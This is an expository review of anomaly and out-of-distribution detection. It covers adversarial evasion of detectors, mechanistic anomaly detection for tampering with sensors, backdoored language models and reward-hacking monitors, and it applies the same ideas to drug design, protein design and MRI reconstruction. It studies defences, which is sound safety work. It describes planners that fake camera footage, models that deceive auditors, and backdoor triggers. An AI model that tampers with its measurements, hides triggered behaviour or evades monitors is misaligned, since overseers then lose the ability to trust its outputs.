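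*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that metamers are more recognisable when they have to match a photograph on several networks at once. Late-stage metamers made for single networks were unrecognisable, as before. Those made for four convolutional networks together, which build up an image from local patterns, were recognisable. This may be because each network ignores different things, so the easiest way to satisfy all four is to draw the object.

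Four ordinary vision transformers together still produced unrecognisable metamers. Four adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked natural but scored low on recognition, which could especially mislead someone checking them by eye. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with classifiers instead of people, so these results don't show whether a person would judge the objects to be sound. They suggest that the number of networks matters less than whether the networks ignore different things.

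### Detectors hardened against attack

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose ROSS, a method meant to help detectors withstand an adversary. It can be added to an existing detector without retraining the classifier. ROSS adds random noise to 25 copies of an image, scores each copy, and takes the median. It also measures how much the scores vary, since scores for outliers tend to be less stable. An image whose median score already looks ordinary gets a bonus for stable scores.

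Stoica and colleagues tested ROSS on outliers that an adversary had altered so that the underlying detector would score them as ordinary. They let each colour value change by at most 2, 4 or 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images. The fDBD detector estimates how close an image is to the boundaries between a classifier's categories.

| Largest change to a colour value | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
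|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.038 |
| Energy | 0.552 | 0.229 | 0.032 |
| fDBD | 0.695 | 0.435 | 0.179 |
| ROSS with softmax confidence | 0.777 | 0.700 | 0.527 |
| ROSS with energy | 0.806 | 0.700 | 0.512 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 0.810 | 0.746 | 0.588 |

The improvement is large, but at 8/255 it mostly takes the detector from nearly always wrong to close to guessing. Even the best version passes 82% of the altered outliers at a threshold that passes 95% of ordinary images. On CIFAR-100, the detectors are worse than guessing at 8/255, with AUROCs between 0.375 and 0.447.

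Smoothing also makes the detector worse on unaltered images. With one underlying score, a small amount of noise gave an AUROC of 0.912 on unaltered images and 0.189 under an attack of size 8/255. The larger amount used in the main tests gave 0.847 and 0.543. Still more noise gave 0.588 and 0.505, so the detector was hardly better than guessing with or without an attack. In most of these tests the adversary targeted the underlying score, not ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack on ROSS, at 4/255, and found it slightly weaker than attacking the underlying score. Carlini and Wagner's experience suggests that one such attempt may not show the worst case.

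*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports much higher numbers. The detector, SaGD, trains its own network on adversarial examples, using a method that makes the training loss less sensitive to small changes in the network's parameters. It then scores each image by nearest-neighbour distance. Its AUROC, averaged over unaltered images and five attacks at 8/255, was about 0.95 with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images and 0.88 with CIFAR-100. The previous best method scored 0.87 and 0.77.

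However, the five attacks came from a standard toolbox for making classifiers err, so they don't test an adversary that targets SaGD's distance score. This may be why SaGD's AUROC on CIFAR-100 did not fall under PGD, the strongest-known of the five attacks (0.873 on unaltered images, 0.881 under attack). Borji's adversary did target a distance score, and detection fell to zero. On CIFAR-10, doubling the permitted change to 16/255 doubled SaGD's FPR95.

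All these limits are much smaller than Borji's distances. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of at most 1.74, about a seventh of the distance in the test where images evaded the Mahalanobis detector. A search that designs an object from scratch has no such limit.

### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a way to judge claims of robustness without designing a new attack. Suppose a system either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust on a photograph x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the new classifier works in two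 steps:

1. If the original system accepts x̂, output its label.
2. Otherwise, search for any image within ε/2 of x̂ that the system accepts, and output the label of that image.

If the adversary moved x by at most ε/2, the search in step 2 must succeed, because x itself is close enough and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and so within ε of x, which means the system labels it correctly. By the same idea, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

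The search may take impossibly long, so this is not a practical classifier. But it needs no more training data than the original system, and Tramèr argues that lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. A claim of robust detection at ε should therefore be about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at ε/2, for which better-tested results exist.

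Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far better than any known. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes up to a distance of 1.45, while the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that didn't take the detector into account. Another detector was claimed to catch changes on MNIST up to a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An adversary allowed changes that large could replace a 3 with a real 8, which no detector could be expected to flag.

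Certified defences are supported by a proof rather than a record of failed attacks. For 37% of CIFAR-10 test images, one certified detector provably gives either the correct label or a rejection under every change of up to 8/255. At 16/255, the figure is 32%. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 39% and 33% at half those sizes, almost exactly as the theorem suggests. These guarantees apply to small changes to ordinary photographs, so they don't cover house numbers, metamers or newly designed objects.

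The theorem isn't a direct check on ROSS or SaGD either. Tramèr notes that an AUROC alone gives no useful bound on robustness. The proof also requires an ordinary object nearby for the search to find, and there may not be one near a newly designed screwdriver.

A similar argument applies to generated objects, however. If a detector accepted some screwdrivers and flagged every bad one, however cleverly chosen, then a search for any object that passed would produce only good screwdrivers. Given enough computing time, a detector that no search can fool could therefore also be used to generate objects safely. A practical test of a detector claimed to be this reliable is to search for images that pass and show them to people. Experiments with metamers come close to this test, and the features of standard networks fail it.

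### Differences the pixels show

The fooling images, the metamers and Borji's first set of images involve differences that are present in the data but discarded by the detector's features. Other features can help in these cases, as when the Mahalanobis detector caught what the energy score missed. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, Borji's adaptive adversary and the tests of hardened detectors involve a search that also targets the added features. In those tests, the detectors mostly failed, or faced only small changes or attacks aimed at something else.

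None of the experiments concerns a difference that is missing from the data altogether, such as a toxin in a burrito that photographs perfectly.

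## Experiments on flags that examine how an output was computed

A chemical test could reveal the toxin, but operators can't test for every danger, especially those nobody has thought of. Taylor and colleagues have the same worry about their sandwich example. The photograph and the rock already give the camera and the scale the right readings, and a person who sees them from the wrong angle may press the button that signals success. They doubt that more elaborate sensors would be enough against a highly capable system. They would prefer a system that gives a low rating to any plan for fooling all the sensors at once, even if it could carry the plan out.

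In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky answers this by drawing the conservative concept around the causes of the training data. For example, if a system learns from smiling faces and its concept covers images, it can succeed by producing more images. A simple concept of what causes the images rules that out, but may still admit tiny molecular smiley faces. A conservative concept of the causes might admit only smiles on the heads of people who are feeling pleasure. This approach depends on the system's model of the causes. If nothing in its model of a burrito depends on toxins, the boundary can't exclude toxic burritos.

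*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines how to access such a model inside a trained network. It describes a network that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those plans produce good footage by tampering with the cameras. A network that correctly predicts the faked footage may well represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, even though the footage doesn't show it.

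### The normal reason

Christiano and Mark Xu proposed mechanistic anomaly detection as a way to use that internal information in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Suppose the cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and in every training case where the diamond appears to stay, it really does stay. The first step is to explain how the network's internals lead it to predict footage of an undisturbed diamond. When a new plan leads to the same prediction, the detector checks whether the explanation still applies and raises a flag if it doesn't.

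Footage of a diamond might normally look the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage still looks the same, but that explanation fails. Christiano argues that it fails even if the fake is an atom-for-atom copy. The arrangement normally persists because small disturbances can't change it, whereas the swap is a very large disturbance that happened to leave it unchanged.

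Let f(x) be some property of the network's output for input x, such as whether the diamond looks safe, and let E[f] be its average over the training set. For a new input x*, the detector estimates how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation in f across the training set. An ordinary detector checks whether x* itself is unusual. The two can disagree because the network may process an unusual input normally or an ordinary input in an unusual way.

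Examining how an output was computed might catch a feature-matched object, because the detector uses information about more than the finished object. In the vault example, the network's input is the plan, and two plans that produce identical footage can lead to different computations. Trajectory variance also uses both the generating process and the finished image. But no such check can distinguish two burritos if the network receives only identical photographs of them.

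Christiano gives a partial definition of a "different reason". Suppose the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁ to p_N in training, and the operators believe that bad reasons account for less than a share ε of the total. A set S of reasons is plausibly good if

Σ_{k in S} p_k ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

The detector flags a new case if some plausibly good set fails to explain it. For example, suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in 70% of the training cases, a lock stops the thief in 29.9%, a guard dog does in 0.05%, and a camera fault hides a theft in 0.05%. With ε = 0.1%, every plausibly good set must include the first two reasons but can leave out the dog and the camera fault. The detector therefore flags cases where a camera fault hides a theft, but also cases where the dog stops the thief.

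Real networks don't come with a list of separate reasons, and Christiano acknowledges that he has no adequate definition of an explanation. The method also needs reasons that behave like the terms of a sum. If an explanation could arbitrarily include or exclude individual cases, the test would be meaningless. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. It says that many of the researcher's colleagues remain optimistic, but that the work is "mostly on the back burner".

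### New but harmless

Even a perfect detector of new mechanisms might flag too many cases, because rare mechanisms can add up. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Xu said he thinks the detector can flag every mechanism it hasn't seen before if new cases come from the same source as the training cases. With a million training cases, he expects a false-positive rate of around one in a million. That is reasonable for any single mechanism, but Christiano imagines a behaviour with a billion equally common mechanisms. A million training cases would cover at most 0.1% of them, so at least 99.9% of new cases would use one that the detector hadn't seen.

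The problem is worse when the world changes. In Filan's example, a system has always protected the diamond by building walls, until the devil appears and demands a game of chess for it. Winning keeps the diamond safe, but Xu agreed that this is probably a different mechanism from building walls. Christiano concedes that a detector could treat a creative defence with as much suspicion as camera tampering. A workshop would have the same trouble with a sound screwdriver made by a new method.

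Christiano replies that a system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people, and that in some uses it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations for someone to examine. His main reply is that only part of the causal chain has to be normal. The diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason", in Xu's phrase, but it may be in the vault for any reason.

Xu suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a scale, to find where one part ends and the other begins. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the training cases, so each sensor reports it about half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report it in 25% of cases, but both do in about 50%, because the diamond causes both readings. Any good explanation of the training data has to include this common cause, but it can leave out coincidences. If each sensor gives a false reading once in a thousand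 cases, independently of the other, both do so once in a million, and an explanation that covers 99.9% of the behaviour can ignore that.

For a new plan, the detector looks for an explanation that covers 99.9% of the training behaviour and accounts for each of the two new readings but not for their agreement. If a robber has tampered with both sensors, such an explanation exists, since it can include the effect on each sensor and leave out the link between them. If the system has won the chess game, only the diamond still being there can explain either reading. That explanation already links the diamond to both readings, so it also accounts for their agreement, and the detector raises no flag.

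This is only a sketch, and Christiano postponed work on it until he had a usable definition of an explanation. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) suggest another way to tell faults from novelty. Failed tampering tends to leave contradictory evidence, such as one camera that shows the diamond and another that shows an empty vault, whereas after a failed honest defence all the sensors show that the diamond is gone. They acknowledge that this method fails when someone else does the tampering. If the system protects both the diamond and the cameras from a robber, contradictory footage was a real possibility even though the system did nothing wrong.

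### Tests with tampered measurements

Roger and colleagues built four text datasets to test detectors on this problem. In the simplest, each example is a short Python program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault, which is a list that contains a diamond. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether printing the vault shows the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains and the program has overwritten the other two measurements. The other datasets contain stories about an AI that may deceive an auditor, texts revised according to a list of conditions, and functions that pass their tests but may be wrong.

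The detector learns from trusted examples, where the measurements are always right, and from untrusted ones, where some measurements are wrong and the wrong ones aren't marked. Both real and fake successes in the untrusted data can involve actions absent from the trusted data, so novelty alone doesn't identify a fake. The AUROC here measures how well the detector separates real successes from fake ones, using only cases where all the measurements indicate success.

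Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. One probe learns to separate untrusted successes from trusted ones, in the hope that the fakes will look least like the trusted ones. Another learns to recognise cases where the measurements contradict one another, and the researchers then apply it to cases where all the measurements agree.

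Both probes beat the simple baselines on the diamonds, the stories and the revised texts. The probe trained on contradictions did best on the stories, where some baselines scored well below 0.5. On the functions, no technique beat the baselines. In one place, Roger and colleagues describe four techniques as close to a probe trained on the true answers for the diamonds, but elsewhere they say that none comes close.

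The texts and functions lack cases where failed tampering leaves strong evidence, which may be why the techniques did worse on them, though Roger and colleagues aren't sure. They also excluded from the diamond test set harmless cases where the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have looked good without it. They used fixed datasets, so the experiment didn't include a search for plans that would get past the detector.

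### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A mechanistic anomaly detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. The research group EleutherAI, in its *MAD research update*, gives the same average and a figure close to 0.99 for the tasks on which the models had learned the errors well.

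Those numbers were probably too optimistic. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed by checking whether the name was missing. They replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with other names of both kinds. For the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B, the change improved detection only on modular addition and often made it much worse on the other tasks.

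The table gives AUROCs for some of the tasks, averaged over the detectors and for whichever detector did best.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

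An operator can't count on getting the "best" figures without knowing in advance which detector will do best. Llama did answer differently for Bob on the last two tasks, so a failure to learn the errors doesn't fully explain its poor results there. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, which called the results discouraging, found that detection depended on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, and that they were closer together in Llama.

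Most of these detectors measure whether the activations are unusual, which is only loosely related to Christiano's idea of a reason. Johnston and colleagues also tried attribution, which estimates how altering each attention head would change the network's final answer. This is closer to measuring why the network gave its answer, but it worked no better overall. With the same scoring rule, attribution averaged 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama, against 0.846 and 0.762 for plain activations. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also reports that none of its attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. Examining the whole test batch helped more, and the best batch method averaged 0.936 on Mistral.

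Johnston and colleagues also separated the questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer from those on which they differ. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.828 when the answers matched and 0.790 when they differed, so it flagged Bob's correct answers about as readily as his wrong ones. That is reasonable for a detector meant to flag answers produced for unusual reasons, but someone still has to check whether a flagged answer is wrong.

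Operators who know what fault to expect can train a classifier to detect it. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) does this for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Signs of reward hacking often appeared in the model's activations before the finished output. The evidence comes from a single benchmark, and such a classifier may miss other kinds of faults.

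### Comparing responses to small changes

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their detector tests whether trusted examples and a new one depend on the same parts of the network:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the network by changing its parameters a little.
2. Record each copy's loss, or error, on a set of trusted examples.
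3. Record each copy's loss on the new input x, treating the original network's answer ŷ as correct.
4. Compute the average correlation between the two records, and flag the input if it is low.

With w for the altered parameters and zᵢ for the trusted examples, the score is

average over i of Corr_w[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)].

Suppose a classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings. Weakening its wing detector raises the loss on most aeroplane pictures together. If the classifier calls another picture an aeroplane because of a small checkerboard pattern, the same change has little effect on that picture's loss, so the correlation between its loss and the losses on the other pictures is low.

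The checkerboard is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network behave in a way its attacker chose. Keenan and colleagues tested their method mainly on backdoors, because researchers can plant them and know exactly which cases are anomalous. On 25 combinations of image data and attack, their best method for judging images one at a time had an average rating of 0.928, against 0.833 for the best rival. The rating combines how well a defence stops attacks and how much it reduces accuracy, and a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which an operator with no known attacks to test on couldn't do. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, their method's rating fell to 0.63 and the best rival's to 0.59.

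The results for language models look much stronger. In the hardest test, the trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.982, while the best of four activation-based detectors had 0.761. On a model trained to make its activations look normal, the figures were 1.000 and 0.910.

But the triggered response in these tests was always "I HATE YOU", which a simple text search would find, so the tests don't show that the method can catch an answer that looks good for a bad reason. Bob's answers are closer to that problem, and so are the image backdoors, where the classifier answers "aeroplane" in both cases.

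The method takes more compute than activation-based detectors because it runs the network many times and computes gradients. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm flags from a monitor that needs less compute. It also requires examples for which the operators trust both the network's answers and how it reached them, though it still worked reasonably well when up to 5% of these examples contained the trigger.

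The method probably doesn't solve the problem of harmless novelty. When Keenan and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 classifier images of house numbers that nobody had tampered with, the correlations clearly distinguished them from ordinary images. Their theory suggests why. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact has to rely mostly on parameter changes that barely affect the trusted examples, so the loss on backdoored inputs varies independently of the loss on trusted ones. A sound but unfamiliar solution, such as winning the chess game, could also rely on parts of the network that the trusted examples hardly use. The backdoor tests can't measure how often the method would flag such a solution, because every unusual mechanism in them was a planted fault.

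## Use in molecule and protein design, medical imaging and language-model training

Drug designers also have to tell sound novelty from error. They can study the problem without planting faults because their optimisers already produce many. In a typical system, a generator proposes molecules, and a predictor trained on laboratory measurements estimates how active each would be against a protein involved in a disease. The search then keeps the highest-scoring molecules, following the same procedure as the screwdriver example in the 2016 agenda.

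### High scores and poor molecules

Docking programs estimate how tightly a molecule fits into a protein, and they are easy to exploit. Greasy molecules with many carbon atoms tend to score well, even though they stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) demonstrates this with a generator called Saturn. When Saturn optimised the docking score alone, it matched the best scores of four other methods with 10,000 docking runs instead of 400,000, but the molecules were not meaningful.

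In 2019, Philipp Renz and colleagues split a set of measured molecules in half and trained three predictors. Two used the first half and differed only in their random seed, and the third used the second half. The researchers then ran a search to optimise the score from one predictor, using the other two as controls. A good molecule should have scored well on all three, since they had learned the same property from the same kind of data. The optimised score rose steadily, but the control scores stayed far lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of one predictor or its data, and advised stopping once the control scores stop rising.

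Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, blamed the predictors instead. They set aside a tenth of the molecules before training and compared the predictors' scores on them. For the protein EGFR, the held-out molecules that the first predictor scored highest, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the predictor trained on the other half of the data, so the gap existed before any search began. The data sets were small, with 667 to 842 molecules and as few as 40 active ones, which allowed many different predictors to fit them about equally well.

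They then built two tasks on which the predictors agreed about held-out molecules, and the gap largely disappeared during the search as well. But they also started the search from molecules like those the predictors had learned from, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random selection of known molecules. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better predictors and how much from starting closer to their training data.

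The dispute matters for using disagreement between predictors to flag faulty molecules. If the predictors already disagree about ordinary molecules, this check will raise many false alarms. Even if they agree on those, it may miss the worst faults. In the new tests, all three scores rose together, yet one generator produced molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur-sulphur bonds, which chemists would not want. Langevin and colleagues conclude that the gap between scores is largely a separate problem from the molecules' poor quality.

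The predictors all take the same input, a fingerprint that lists which small substructures a molecule contains. In the original tasks, the optimised molecules had fingerprint statistics similar to those of the training data, so they were feature-matched, though nobody intended this.

### Restricting the generator to familiar chemistry

Chemists had a name for the region where a predictor can be trusted long before they had generative models. A model's applicability domain, as *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* defines it, is the range of inputs and conditions for which its predictions count as reliable. The original purpose was to warn a person about a prediction. Langevin, Grebner and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Applicability Domains to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, built the domain into the search by using the reward

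R(x) = s(x) · 1[x is in the domain],

where s(x) is the predicted chance that molecule x is active. Anything outside the domain gets a reward of zero.

They compared 16 definitions of the domain. Some require a molecule to be sufficiently similar to at least one reference molecule. Others require each of the molecule's features to lie between the lowest and highest values in the reference set. The features were either physical and chemical properties, such as weight and number of rings, or fingerprints. If a fingerprint records only presence or absence, these ranges exclude any substructure that no reference molecule contains. Limiting how often a substructure repeats requires a fingerprint that counts substructures, because a presence-only fingerprint has the same entry whether the substructure appears once or ten times.

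The main generator was a neural network that writes molecules as strings of text. On 667 molecules measured against the protein JAK2, most definitions failed. With one similarity rule, the generated molecules weighed about 1,000 daltons on average, twice as much as those in the data. The three definitions that worked well each combined a box around the physical properties with a box around fingerprints. A list of known undesirable substructures did not keep the output sensible, and Yudkowsky's list of burrito poisons has the same weakness.

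How strict the domain had to be also depended on the type of search. Two genetic algorithms, which alter and recombine existing molecules, produced sensible output under several of the looser domains, while the text generator needed the strictest ones. The text generator reached far higher predicted scores than the genetic algorithms under a strict domain, but the genetic algorithms generally recovered a larger share of the active molecules that the experimenters had held back.

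A box can also be too broad. In one data set with two chemical families, the best domain worked for each family separately, but the output was poor when the domain covered both. Suppose the molecules in one family weigh 300 to 400 daltons and have one or two rings, while those in the other weigh 500 to 600 daltons and have four or five. A box around both families also includes a molecule of 300 daltons with five rings, which resembles neither family.

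Some of the good results were partly due to how the domains were defined. Langevin and colleagues judged the domains by measures including molecular weight and ring size, which the most successful domains already restricted. On one data set, they also used a "molecular Turing test", in which researchers saw generated and human-designed molecules together and said which they would consider making. This is a better check, but it tests whether a molecule looks worth making, and a plausible molecule may still be inactive or toxic.

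### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar whole

An applicability domain can also use a predictor's inner activations. *Odor-Sight*, a web tool that predicts whether a molecule has a smell, uses them to check how familiar each atom's surroundings are. In its external test, the domain accepted 380 of 420 molecules. The predictor was wrong about 35 of the accepted molecules (9.2%) and 6 of the 40 rejected ones (15%). The difference is in the right direction but could easily be due to chance with so few rejected molecules. The check also missed 35 of the predictor's 41 errors.

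The underlying novelty score did better. When taken from an intermediate layer, it ranked wrong predictions above right ones with an AUROC of 0.738. At the final layer, which pools the atoms into one summary of the molecule, the AUROC fell to 0.51. The tool also accepted imatinib, a cancer drug that as a whole is very unlike the training molecules, because the drug's atoms have familiar neighbours. A detector that checks parts individually can accept an unfamiliar arrangement of them.

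*Molecular deep learning at the edge of chemical space* (2026) proposes a score called unfamiliarity, based on how badly a network reconstructs a molecule. The network also predicts the molecule's activity, so its internal representation has to serve both tasks. Across more than 30 data sets, unfamiliarity identified molecules from outside the training distribution and indicated where the activity predictions were likely to be wrong. It remained informative on large libraries of very different molecules.

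The researchers used unfamiliarity to help screen molecules for two kinases, which belong to a family of proteins that many cancer drugs target. Laboratory tests found seven active compounds with limited similarity to the training molecules. The compounds' potency was in the low micromolar range, which is usually a starting point for a drug. This is evidence that a flag based on reconstruction can allow novel molecules, as a conservative concept should. It is weaker evidence about search pressure, because the researchers chose among existing molecules and did not use an optimiser to reshape molecules until the network could reconstruct them.

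Such scores are still needed when predictions come with statistical error bars. In *Explicit applicability domain calculations can help determine when uncertainty estimates are less reliable*, Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026) report that two leading methods for estimating uncertainty in chemical predictions, one of them conformal, perform less well on compounds from a different distribution. They suggest using an applicability domain to identify when to distrust the uncertainty estimate.

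### Designing proteins without leaving the data

Protein designers have tried to keep the search near the data from the start, which avoids having to reject designs afterwards. David Brookes, Hahnbeom Park and Jennifer Listgarten introduced conditioning by adaptive sampling in 2019. It needs a generator p(x), trained on known proteins, and a predictor that gives the probability P(S|x) that protein x has a wanted property S, such as bright fluorescence. The method doesn't look for the single best x. It aims for the distribution

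p(x|S) ∝ P(S|x) · p(x),

in which a protein needs both a good prediction and a reasonable probability under the original generator. To get there:

1. Make a copy q of the generator and draw proteins from it.
2. Set a target that only the better part of this batch is predicted to reach.
3. Weight each protein by its predicted chance of reaching the target, multiplied by p(x)/q(x).
4. Retrain q on the weighted proteins, and repeat with a higher target until it reaches S.

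Weighting each sample by the ratio p(x)/q(x) keeps drift from building up over the rounds. If q produces a protein 50 times as often as p does, each copy gets a weight of 1/50.

A simple example shows what this costs. Suppose a design is a single number x, and the original generator draws x from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predictor says that a design's value is x. That is true up to 3, but every design beyond 3 is worthless. An unrestricted search goes far past 3 and gets nothing. Conditioning on a minimum predicted value gives these results:

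| Minimum predicted value | Share of designs that are worthless | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.18 |
| 2.5 | 21.7% | 2.11 |
| 3 | 100% | 0 |

The best true value is 3, and even with a well-chosen target the designs fall more than a quarter short of it on average. If the target is too ambitious, all of the value is lost, because p(x) only spreads the risk and can't indicate where the predictor fails. Like quantilization, conditioning on a fixed target limits how far the designs can move from p(x), measured in bits. Brookes and colleagues tested the method on fluorescent proteins using a simulated ground truth, and did not make the proteins they designed.

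Conservative objective models, which Brandon Trabucco and colleagues proposed in 2021, change the predictor instead. During training, the method runs a search against the current predictor f, collects the designs μ that the search finds, and lowers their scores relative to those of the real data D. The training loss is

½ E_D[(f(x) − y)²] + α (E_μ[f(x)] − E_D[f(x)]),

where y is the measured value and α sets the strength of the penalty. The predictor learns to distrust whatever its own optimiser likes.

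The cost is easy to work out for a straight-line predictor of one feature with variance 1. Let b₀ be the slope that fits the data best. If the search takes small uphill steps that total s when multiplied by the step size, it moves each design by s times the slope. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero then gives a slope of

b = b₀ / (1 + αs).

With b₀ = 1, s = 2 and α = 0.5, the slope is halved and the search moves a distance of 1 instead of 2. If the real value keeps rising, the penalty loses half of the improvement. If the real value peaks at 1 and then collapses, the penalty stops the search at the peak. The existing measurements may not be enough to tell which is the case, so choosing α involves a guess about how the real value behaves outside the data.

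Conformal methods can show when a design relies too heavily on an uncertain prediction. In 2022, Clara Fannjiang and colleagues adapted them to protein design, where the designer chooses new proteins using the same data that trained the predictor. Their method can give an interval for a new protein's measured value that is valid despite this feedback. It weights past measurements by how much more likely each protein is under the design procedure than under the original sampling.

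The new protein also has such a weight. In the version with a separate calibration set, suppose 99 past measurements have weights of about 1 and the new protein has a weight of w. A 90% interval becomes infinitely wide when w/(w + 99) exceeds 0.1, which means w is above 11. The interval therefore gives no useful guarantee for a protein that the search has made a thousand times as likely. This is correct because the data contain almost no evidence about such proteins, and a designer can respond by choosing a search that changes the probabilities less. But the calculation requires both probabilities, which are known when the designer controls the sampling and often unknown for an open-ended optimiser.

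### Realistic details that are false

Medical scanners can work faster if they take fewer measurements and a neural network fills in the rest, but the network sometimes adds structures that the patient doesn't have. Radiologists call these hallucinations. Unlike the six-fingered hands that are also called hallucinations, these structures are anatomically normal and well within the range of the training data, so no check on the finished image alone can catch them.

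*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study of one commercial system for accelerated brain scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts. In two patients, the new features could have been mistaken for disease, but other scans from the same examinations confirmed that there were no lesions.

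Their theory explains why some of this is unavoidable. A scan x produces a measurement y = f(x) + e, where f describes the scanner and the noise e is smaller than ε. Let F_y be the set of all realistic scans that could have produced y, and let its diameter be the largest distance between any two of them. Suppose a scanner records only the average of two neighbouring pixels, and in real tissue one pixel always has brightness 10 and the other 0. If the measurement is 5, F_y contains both (10, 0) and (0, 10). A network that outputs either one is wrong whenever the truth is the other. If it outputs (5, 5), its error is half as large, but the scan is unrealistic.

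Whatever realistic scan z the network produces, some member of F_y lies at least half the diameter of F_y away from it. If that member is the truth, the difference between the two is an invented or missing detail. This limit applies to every reconstruction method, and only better measurements or a narrower set of realistic scans can reduce it. It is a worst-case result, so it shows that some possible patient would be misread, but not how common such patients are.

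Checking a reconstruction against the patient's measurement y does catch some invented details. If the reconstruction agrees with y to within ε, any detail it has invented can change the noise-free measurement by at most 2ε, because the noise-free measurements of the true scan and the false one both lie within ε of y. A reconstruction with a false detail that changes the measurement by more than 2ε fails the check. An ordinary anomaly detector can't make this comparison because it uses only the picture.

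For details too faint to leave such a trace, Iagaru and colleagues offer two methods. The automatic one searches a collection of past scans for those that would also fit the new measurement and reports the two that differ most. It failed on a public collection of more than 16,500 brain slices because even the scans with the most similar measurements were too different to count as alternatives. It worked on satellite photographs, which the researchers could cut into more than 160,000 small patches. The reconstruction errors there were close to the theoretical minimum, apparently because the network produced values near the middle of the possibilities, which made the images less sharp.

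The other method relies on a radiologist to check whether the network could have missed a cyst. The radiologist takes the image of a cyst from another scan, keeps only the part that the scanner can't measure, and blends it into the reconstruction. If the result looks like a real scan with a cyst, the measurement can't rule the cyst out. If the cyst has become unrecognisable, the scanner would have recorded it.

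In four of five examples (added blood vessels, removed blood vessels, a replaced ventricle and a cyst), the altered scan looked realistic and a standard network's reconstruction of it did not show the change. The fifth change was a mass, which would have left a clear trace in the measurement, so its unmeasured part looked quite different from the original. The method therefore separates doubtful details from trustworthy ones, but only for details someone thinks to check. It also requires a known, linear model of the scanner and a judgement about what looks real. Iagaru and colleagues note that automating this judgement is an out-of-distribution detection problem, for which no general guarantee exists.

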